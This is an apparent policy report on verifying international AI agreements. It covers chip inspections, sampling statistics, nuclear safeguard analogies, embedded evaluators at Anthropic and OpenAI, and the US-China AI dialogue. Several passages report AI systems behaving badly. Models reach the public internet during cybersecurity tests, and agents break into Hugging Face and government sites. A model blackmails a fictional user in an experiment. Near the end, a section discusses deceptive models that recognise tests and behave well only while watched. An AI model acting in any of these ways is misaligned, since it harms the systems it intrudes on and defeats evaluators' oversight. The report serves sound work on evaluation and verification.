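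The inspectors then choose serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips with those numbers. A matching label alone is weak evidence. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that people linked to Super Micro had set out non-working replica servers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and checking labels for tampering. A stronger test is to switch on the chip and have it sign a message with its built-in key.

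Serial numbers don't show how the chips connect to one another, which matters because large training runs need fast links between many chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting those links. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would have enough capacity for a chatbot's answers but not for the updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code.

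Inspectors could also compare the site's power use with its inventory. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so 10,000 undeclared H100s would add about 13 MW. The comparison is harder at a site that mixes old and new chips or runs a lot of other equipment.

Before leaving, the inspectors can install seals and cameras. The IAEA uses both so that inspectors can rely on an earlier count if the seals are intact and the recordings show that nobody touched the material. Data centers are harder to seal than nuclear stores because staff have to replace failed chips. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year cited earlier, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, and staff would break a seal more than once a day. The two sides would need a repair procedure, such as opening racks only in view of a camera and keeping each failed chip for the next visit.

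### How many chips to check

Suppose that 5 percent of the chips on a site's inventory are missing. The chance that one random check finds a chip in its place is 0.95, and the chance that 59 checks all do is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

Checking 59 chips therefore gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear materials from declared facilities. The inspectors would need to check 45 chips to meet that standard.

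As with random return requests, the number of chips inspectors must check depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. If a violator removes 10,000 chips from a site with 100,000, inspectors need 29 checks for a 95 percent chance of detecting the removal.

The calculation assumes that the operator committed to the inventory before the visit and cannot delete the missing chips from it. It also assumes that staff cannot predict the sample or fetch the chosen chips from another building in time. Finally, it assumes that inspectors recognise every replica. If they recognise only half of them, the sample has to grow from 59 to 119 chips. Sampling the inventory cannot detect chips that the operator never listed, so the inspectors also have to search the building.

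A mismatch can have an innocent explanation. If the inventory is a year old, ordinary repairs will have changed about 0.45 percent of the chips, and a sample of 59 has a 23 percent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors therefore need recent repair records before they can treat one missing chip as a sign of cheating.

The frequency of visits also matters. The IAEA typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. By the same reasoning, monthly visits could come too late to stop a violator who diverts 10,000 H100s and finishes a run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. If the violator diverted only 1,000, quarterly visits would give inspectors three chances to notice the missing chips before the same run ended.

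### From video calls to permanent inspectors

Avellar and Grunewald rate three forms of inspection. The table adds two that they do not rate.

| Form | What the inspectors can do | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote video | Watch through cameras installed at the site | Medium | Relatively Invasive (only for setup) |
| Guided video walkthrough | Direct an employee who carries a camera | Medium | Relatively Invasive |
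| Visit to a declared site | Choose, handle and test the equipment | High | Invasive |
| Challenge inspection | Enter a suspected site at short notice, even if nobody declared it | Not rated | Not rated |
| Permanent presence | Watch the site or its exits continuously | Not rated | Not rated |

Remote video has precedents in arms control, such as the remote-controlled cameras that United Nations inspectors installed at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. But an operator could now replace a camera's feed with AI-generated video of a compliant building. Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that prove their identity with a built-in key and stand within view of one another, along with laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment. A cheating operator would then have to deceive several systems at once.

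In a guided walkthrough, the auditor tells an employee where to go and which racks to open. The employee might have to hold up a code that the auditor has just chosen, which makes a prepared recording useless. A walkthrough exposes less over time than fixed cameras, which could record deliveries, staff routines and new construction for months. Avellar and Grunewald call fixed cameras invasive "only for setup", but they seem to overlook this ongoing exposure.

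A visit gives inspectors more ways to detect a fake, but an announced visit also gives the operator time to prepare one. Avellar and Grunewald's "High" rating covers both scheduled and unannounced visits, and it seems too high for scheduled ones. The IAEA's standard agreements required 24 hours' notice for some inspections, and a later supplement, the Additional Protocol, reduced this to two hours. An operator would struggle to move thousands of chips in two hours but could easily stop a training run and delete the files. Short notice therefore helps inspectors much more with counting chips than with finding out how people have used them.

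Challenge inspections cover undeclared sites. The IAEA's standard agreements allow "special inspections" of these sites, but Baker finds that in practice the agency has first needed credible evidence of a violation. It did not carry one out in Syria after Israel bombed a building that news outlets suspected of housing a reactor. The Additional Protocol made access to suspected sites much easier.

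Inspectors also need to know where to look. The IAEA has investigated sites in four countries that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and in three of those countries it did so mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. A challenge inspection for AI would similarly depend on satellites, informants and financial records. Violations can continue when a treaty has no such procedure. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme continued until defectors exposed it.

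A host might accept challenge inspections more readily if the treaty limited their number. However, a dispute over such a quota helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 test-ban treaty. A low quota would make inspectors reluctant to act on weak evidence, and it would let a violator operate more freely once the inspectors had used up their visits.

How intrusive permanent inspectors are depends largely on where they are allowed to go. The United States and the Soviet Union sent teams of 30 to live near missile factories in each other's territory, at three sites in total. The monitors watched the fence and examined anything leaving the site that was large enough to hold a banned missile. They did not enter the factory, so they may have learned less about its work than a visitor could in one day inside.

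Scher and Thiergart think joint monitoring of data-center exits could be ready in less than two years. Guards would have a harder job than at a missile factory, because a person can carry an AI chip in a bag. But removing 10,000 chips that way would take many trips, and a truckload would be much easier to notice. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and would require continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared facilities, including by in-person inspectors.

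### Inspecting chip factories

Inspectors at data centers can confirm that a registry is accurate only if every chip is registered. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make the most advanced AI chips, so inspecting the factories could take far fewer people than inspecting the data centers. They judge that factory inspections would be technically feasible within a year. Inspectors would compare production with each factory's declared capacity, interview employees and audit the stock.

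A factory could cheat by under-reporting its output or running undeclared machines. Baker suggests installing counters on the production machines and comparing the factory's purchases of materials with its reported output. Inspectors could also check the floor plan for hidden rooms and watch the exits for unreported shipments. Chip owners could also cheat, by falsely reporting that they had melted down old chips and continuing to use them. Inspectors could watch the destruction, or the treaty could require owners to store old chips until they were obsolete.

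Countries that host chip factories may resist inspections because the factories contain valuable trade secrets. In negotiations over nuclear safeguards, states objected most to monitoring of the industries they led. Major uranium and thorium producers, for example, opposed safeguards on mining and ore processing. Taiwan and South Korea could have similar worries about their chip factories. Inspectors could instead monitor the exits, which would let them count the chips a factory ships without seeing how it makes them.

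### What inspectors could learn by accident

An inspector who comes to count chips will also see other things. Empty racks and spare electrical equipment may show how much the owner plans to expand. Labels on locked cages may identify customers, and a separately guarded room may suggest military work. The positions of doors and cameras would help someone planning theft or sabotage.

Arms-control negotiators deal with this problem through managed access, a set of inspection rules that lets the host protect unrelated secrets while the inspector checks what both sides agreed to verify. Under START I, the host escorted inspectors, controlled their travel and checked their equipment. In New START inspections, the host put a soft cover over the front of an opened missile so inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design.

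A data center could cover customers' names and turn off its screens while leaving the serial numbers visible. A sealed military room is harder to inspect, because the cover that protects a secret could also hide a violation. As a compromise, inspectors could examine the room's power supply and cooling from outside. If the room could draw no more than 1 MW, it could power only about 770 H100s.

*An International Agreement* suggests that more sensitive facilities might rely more on automated verification and give foreign inspectors less physical access. This would protect military secrets, but it would also give a violator a reason to call a site sensitive and put forbidden work there. Emergency exemptions create the same problem. START I, for example, let either side suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis.

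The IAEA's record on secrecy is encouraging. Baker cites a 1998 report in which the agency found no substantiated case of an unauthorised disclosure of safeguards information since 1970. But IAEA inspectors work for an international body, and a rival's own officials would have stronger reasons to pass on what they saw. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they let each other's inspectors near their missiles.

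### Which nuclear tools would work for AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools the IAEA uses to assess nuclear programmes. Krawec rates them on technical difficulty, the need for cooperation between states, political interest and the time required. She discusses three of the tools in detail.

Krawec rates a database of public information highest. The IAEA's version automatically collects news reports, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could build a version for AI without anyone's permission, and Epoch AI's database of data centers already covers part of the subject. Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which developers would publish more about their computing, incidents and outside audits than the law requires.

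Inspectors would most need the third tool, a physical inventory listing, but Krawec rates its feasibility as low. Nuclear facilities give the IAEA an itemised list of their material. A data center's equivalent would cover chips, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems, and the operator would submit it confidentially to a central authority. Krawec objects that no authority has the power to demand such a list. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about counting chips because they assume governments already have the political will for an agreement. Both judgements can be right, since operators could compile the lists quickly if states agreed to require them.

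According to Baker's comparison, some nuclear inspection tools would not work for AI, but serial numbers, random samples, seals, cameras and floor-plan checks would need only modest changes. Supply-chain monitoring might even be easier for AI, because advanced chip production is more concentrated than the nuclear industry.

Environmental sampling has no obvious equivalent for AI chips. Uranium processing leaves particles that inspectors can collect by wiping a surface, and the IAEA found such particles at three suspected sites in Iran. If a violator removed 10,000 chips from a building before inspectors arrived, the chips would leave no comparable residue. The inspectors might find unusually large power and cooling systems, but those would not prove what equipment had been there.

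Nuclear inspectors have also never had to establish what software a machine has run. A chip count can confirm that hardware is where its owner declared it to be, which helps enforce a cap, but it cannot confirm the size of a training run or whether a developer tested a model before release. Those checks are a job for evaluators inside laboratories.

The nuclear record also shows the risk of inspecting only declared sites. Baker finds no case in which a state diverted a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. But Iraq came close to building a weapon in secret, partly in buildings next to those inspectors were visiting. Baker finds no known major failure in states that have also adopted the Additional Protocol. More than half of the non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have adopted it, but many have not.

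### Who already accepts inspection

The closest existing practice for AI chips is the end-use check, in which American officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether controlled goods are at the location listed in the export papers. Avellar and Grunewald class on-site inspection as "Established", their label for mechanisms already in use for export controls or other kinds of verification. Buyers have a commercial reason to cooperate because they may lose their supply of American chips if they turn inspectors away. Their consent is therefore weak evidence of whether their governments would accept inspection under a treaty.

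Data Center Validated End Users have accepted further conditions in return for their approved status. Their inventory logs and half-yearly reports would give inspectors a recent list to sample from. Avellar and Grunewald suggest BIS could require inventories from other buyers too.

BIS has limited capacity for visits. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the whole bureau for the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would fully close its resource gap. They would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports and cases where another check had raised suspicion. For comparison, the IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large AI data centers would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less.

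Avellar and Grunewald, writing in September 2026, cite no state that has offered or formally refused to open its AI facilities to foreign treaty inspectors. Their subject is export controls, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that no offer exists. The American checks do not give foreign officials a reciprocal right to inspect data centers in the United States.

One-sided inspection was also a problem in the nuclear negotiations. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that safeguards would put their industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear-weapon states eased that concern by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. Acceptance still grew slowly. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. According to an agency history that Baker quotes, states at the time would have considered short-notice visits "inadmissible infractions of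 national sovereignty".

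## Access to models, records and staff inside AI laboratories

A verifier has to examine the model and the company's own tests to check compliance with a rule that models be tested before release, because counting chips can't show whether the company complied. To check a limit on research, the verifier may also have to read code and question staff.

States might want to limit AI research because better algorithms gradually weaken a compute cap. Chip monitoring can't establish whether this research has stopped. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ operations. Eight H100s at 40 percent utilisation perform that many operations in less than four days. Satellites become unreliable for detecting clusters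 once they are as small as about 10,000 H100s.

### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What the verifier can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a released model | How the public version behaves | Abilities that safeguards block; anything before release |
| Tests before release | Whether agreed tests reveal a danger in time | Later changes; models the company never releases |
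| Tests with safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards | Abilities the testers fail to draw out |
| Internal records and code | Whether the company's tests and reports are sound | Unrecorded work; withheld records |
| Model weights | Whether customers are using the tested model; what further training brings out | Other models |
| Staff interviews | Undocumented work; pressure to skip tests | Whatever staff hide or do not know |
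| Embedded evaluator during training | How the model's behaviour changes as training proceeds | Projects outside the evaluator's access |

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and Scher suggests using such tests to check compliance with a treaty. If states have restricted both computing and research, models should largely stop improving, so an unexplained jump in ability would suggest a violation. Because nobody can yet reliably predict how much a given amount of computing and research will improve a model, a jump could justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

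Tests before release let the verifier object before a model is in use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, to see whether any would sabotage safety research. One was a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. AISI could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for the three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. A tester who sees only the answers cannot tell when two models give the same harmless answer for different reasons.

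Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block such requests. These safeguards can hide an ability without removing it, so evaluators also test versions with weaker safeguards or none. These tests can go wrong. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its models, running with reduced safeguards, had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators, including one run by AISI.

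Internal records let a verifier check how a company reached its conclusions. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Querying the model would not have revealed these problems.

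A verifier with the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, could run its own tests and train the model further to draw out hidden abilities. It could also hash the weights during testing and compare the result with a hash of the weights on the servers that customers use. A match would show that customers are getting the tested model. Developers often compress a model before deploying it, which changes the hash, so the verifier would have to approve each compressed version too. Scher acknowledges that even with the weights, no evaluator can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

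Employees may know about a skipped test or an unrecorded project. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff at the facilities they visit, so a right to interview AI researchers would have a precedent.

An embedded evaluator works inside the laboratory with continuing, employee-like access. The evaluator can compare checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, and read the records from each stage to investigate where a worrying behaviour arose. Someone who receives only the finished model cannot tell which stage produced it.

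Evaluators need time as well as access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated. They initially had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

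### Verifying a ban on research

Scher asks how governments could verify compliance with a ban on research that advances frontier AI, but does not specify which research the ban would cover. The violator could be a state with a secret project, a known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, or a few academics who reject the ban. Scher lists 28 measures, 12 of them for organisations that have declared themselves and accepted monitoring.

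For these organisations, Scher gives automated code review the highest priority. An AI system would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and might report only findings relevant to the ban, such as a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would not see the rest. The verifier would still need evidence that the system had read all the code and that nobody had manipulated it.

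Resident auditors come second on Scher's list. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But they are American officials at American plants, so the practice is weak evidence that a state would give foreign officials the same access to its AI companies.

Companies would probably find it easier to keep records and hand over the ones inspectors request, though Scher considers this weaker evidence than auditors could gather. They could also have at least five employees from different divisions sign regular statements that no banned research is under way. Scher concedes that a highly competent violator could defeat this.

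Chip monitoring can still help once researchers want to use what they have found. A team might discover a better algorithm on eight hidden chips, but it would need many more to train a large model with it. If the team used a monitored cluster, inspectors who reviewed the training code could notice a method that was unknown before the ban. The team might also need a larger cluster before that stage, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale. Monitoring would not stop a state that also had a large hidden cluster.

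Interviews could cover much of the field. Scher considers it reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, although a very broad definition would include tens of millions. If each interviewer questioned one person a day for 220 days a year, about 140 interviewers could cover 30,000 researchers annually.

The chance of exposing a secret project this way depends heavily on its size. Suppose each participant has an independent 5 percent chance of giving it away. With 50 participants, the chance that at least one does so is

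1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

With five participants, it is only about 23 percent. A state could reduce both figures by choosing loyal staff and coaching them. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but the researcher would then be less likely to speak freely. Scher also considers polygraphs. The CIA and NSA require them for all their personnel, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

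Interviews will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research. A covert project would need fewer people, and a violator can copy an AI system far more easily than recruit an expert. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can do it only on chips they know about. Scher therefore considers secret data centers the hardest problem, and is still unsure how easily states could verify a ban.

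A ban could reduce research even if verification were poor. Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut effort on this research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though the estimate is described in the paper as speculative. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

### What governments can already ask for

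The European Commission has been able to enforce its power to evaluate general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may evaluate a model to assess compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

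American developers that sell models in Europe are therefore subject to evaluation by a foreign authority. They have a commercial reason to accept this, and the authority is not a military rival. Article 92 does not mention staff interviews or a permanent presence. The act also excludes AI systems used solely for military or national security purposes, which are among the systems a rival state would most want to check.

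In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. An annual audit could check whether a developer had carried out its tests but, like a half-yearly report, it could come after a forbidden training run had ended. Auditors with reliable compute records could still find the run.

Government testing in the United States, as in Britain, depends on agreements with developers. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Anthropic has also given access to a foreign government, though a close ally, by letting Britain's AISI test a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

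Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, this private oversight is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish.

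China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI give regulators access to information about training. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must cooperate with inspections and provide technical and data support. They must also explain where their training data came from, how much there is, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover models that a laboratory keeps for internal use.

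Version 3.0 of China's national AI Safety Governance Framework calls for validation during training, the stage that an embedded evaluator would observe. But it gives outside evaluators no right of access, so a Chinese laboratory could follow it without admitting any.

### The first embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators with employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to do the same. The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak.

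Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. This access falls short of the AAL-3 level described earlier, which requires full access to all models and training data.

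Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. An intermediate tier will give evaluators more information and let them publish without approval, subject to redactions.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. It reached this different view after seeing much of the company's own evidence, including a private version of the report and extensive non-public data.

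OpenAI had tried a smaller exercise before the September pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A treaty verifier would need to return to check such fixes.

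The next month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. The company wanted time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, due to begin in early December. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length from OpenAI's announcement, which gives details of the other two projects.

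| Evaluator and company | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what internal risk assessors see | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and behaviour flagged by monitors | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
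| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their chains of thought and selected internal tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards it for success.)

Access at OpenAI is narrower than what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they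 intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027.

As thezvi points out, none of the four OpenAI projects is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most important gap for an agreement that requires developers to test their models, because such an agreement would need someone to do that checking.

The interview terms are restrictive too. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. They can't publish an employee's claim unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they confirm it independently, although they can report that OpenAI declined to attest. These terms could keep rumours from being published as findings, but they would also discourage an employee from reporting a violation that managers wanted to hide. Staff may already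 be cautious because, according to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration.

### Theft and trade secrets

Model weights are easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fits on a two-terabyte drive. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send it out of the building in about four and a half hours. Letting an evaluator copy the weights would therefore add one more person whom a thief could bribe or hack.

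Developers can reduce this risk by making evaluators work on site. In the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, whose OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI's protocols for the new assessments also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state even without the added risk from evaluators.

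Trade secrets are harder to protect because the evaluator may need to read them. Information about training efficiency, for example, can reveal both how quickly AI is speeding up research and how a competitor could catch up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

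A rival government, like any other reader of that report, could read METR's conclusions but would have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

Evaluators have won some concessions on redactions. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that OpenAI had made redactions. METR can now disclose redactions by Anthropic, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which helps the company's own overseers but not a foreign verifier.

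Two rivals would probably need a method that keeps the evidence inside the laboratory. Scher's automated code review would do this by reporting only violations. Anthropic and AISI have tried a similar approach to model tests, using mutually private evaluations. Such software can check a fact agreed in advance, such as whether a model passed a named test. It is less suited to judging whether the company chose the right tests, the task for which human evaluators have been most useful.

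### Evaluators who depend on the company

Developers choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them. Some evaluators also have money at stake. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has opposed this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it for more than $5 billion, and thezvi thinks its project looks a lot like contract work.

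Evaluators can reduce their dependence on AI companies by refusing payment. METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, although AI companies give it model access and free usage. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Both still need access from the companies to do this work.

METR has so far kept its access to Anthropic despite criticising the company. It publicly found Anthropic's risk assessment inadequate in May and received much deeper access in October. This is only one case, and Anthropic had publicly promised to admit evaluators, so it does not show how a developer would react to a finding that could halt a major product. Evaluators can also withhold a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that the organisation declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6.

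Some safeguards would carry over to a treaty. For example, Transluce will publish which of its requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. States could go further by having an international body select and pay the evaluators, as they do with nuclear inspectors. The developer would then have less power over the evaluators, but would have to admit people it had not chosen.

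### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it has recognised that someone is testing it. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* warns that a deceptive model with this ability could seem harmless during evaluation and behave differently once deployed. The verifier would then misjudge the model even with accurate test records.

Running more tests is only a partial solution. Suppose a model does something forbidden in one of every 1,000 relevant situations. About 3,000 tests would give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The verifier would need about 30,000 tests if the model recognised 90 percent of them and behaved well in all of those, and no number would be enough if it recognised every test.

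Test results can also make a model look worse than it is. In 2025, AISI researchers criticised many studies of "scheming", in which models secretly work against their developers, for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* gives the example of an Anthropic experiment in which a model blackmailed a fictional user after the experimenters had deliberately closed off its other options. They defended the approach as a way to show what a model might do under specific circumstances. That is a reasonable aim for research, but such a result would be poor grounds for accusing another state of breaking a treaty. The parties would have to agree on the tests and the standard of proof beforehand.

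To address test awareness, Apollo proposes deeper access for external evaluators, including access to a model's internal workings, where they could look for signs that the model has recognised a test. Evaluators can also read the model's chain of thought, though part of Apollo's project at OpenAI is to find out whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable.

Records of real use may be better evidence than any test, because the model was doing ordinary work. Apollo plans to examine whether models have tried to subvert their controls during OpenAI's internal use. A developer may use a model internally for months before release, or never release it, so these records, which public access would not reveal, can cover behaviour that no customer has seen.

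## What governments and developers have said about verifying an agreement between states

The United States and China began a formal dialogue on AI in September 2026. Statements by officials and developers around it are the most direct evidence of which checks the two states might accept from each other, though most of that evidence is weak. Anthropic has let METR work in its offices, and the European Commission can demand source code from developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe, but neither arrangement lets the United States or China check what the other is doing. A company that accepts oversight from its own regulator has also not agreed to admit a rival state's inspectors.

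### Weighing the evidence

The first four kinds of evidence in this table are ordered from the strongest sign of acceptance to the weakest. A refusal is evidence against acceptance, and silence is very weak evidence either way.

| Evidence | What it consists of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | A law or treaty obliges a party to submit to a check | The party can repeal the law or leave the treaty |
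| Practice | A party already undergoes the check | The verifier may be an ally, or see only a small part of the work |
| Official proposal | A government or company offers or requests a specific check | The details may disappear in negotiation |
| Statement | An official or executive expresses support or doubt | Words cost little and may not bind colleagues |
| Silence | A party has not addressed the check in public | Nobody may have asked, or the party may be saving a concession |
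| Refusal | A party rejects the check | It may be an opening position, or concern only one version of the check |

Who verifies an agreement can matter more than the kind of evidence they use. China has binding rules on cooperation with Chinese inspectors, but a negotiator would learn more from a single sentence from Beijing about foreign inspectors.

### The September agreement

According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said after the May 2026 Trump-Xi summit in Beijing that the two leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Under such a protocol, each government would guard its own companies' models, and neither would have to limit what it built.

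Little happened over the summer. On 20 September, American officials met a team under Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reports.

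Both governments announced the result at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording, which provides for a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) has the same three elements but keeps the term "artificial intelligence". Neither passage mentions verification, inspections, limits on training or any specific fact that a state must disclose.

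Neither passage includes Bessent's reference to national security, so it is unclear which incidents qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out in mid-November that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. The channel's usefulness would depend on these details. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government websites. If an agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington could warn Beijing only after the developer had noticed the intrusion and told Washington.

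An incident channel is not a verification mechanism, because each state reports on itself and the other cannot tell whether a month without reports means that nothing happened or that an accident was concealed. The channel could still give each state some evidence of the other's honesty. If Chinese engineers traced an attack on Chinese networks to an American model and no warning had come, China would know that the United States had either missed the incident or withheld it. Several such cases would damage China's confidence in anything else the United States declared.

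The AI dialogue is part of trade consultations between China and the US, with He and Bessent in charge, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry counts the September exchange as the first session. When a Bloomberg reporter asked in October when the next meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman referred the question to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Separately, the two countries are working on crisis communication between their militaries.

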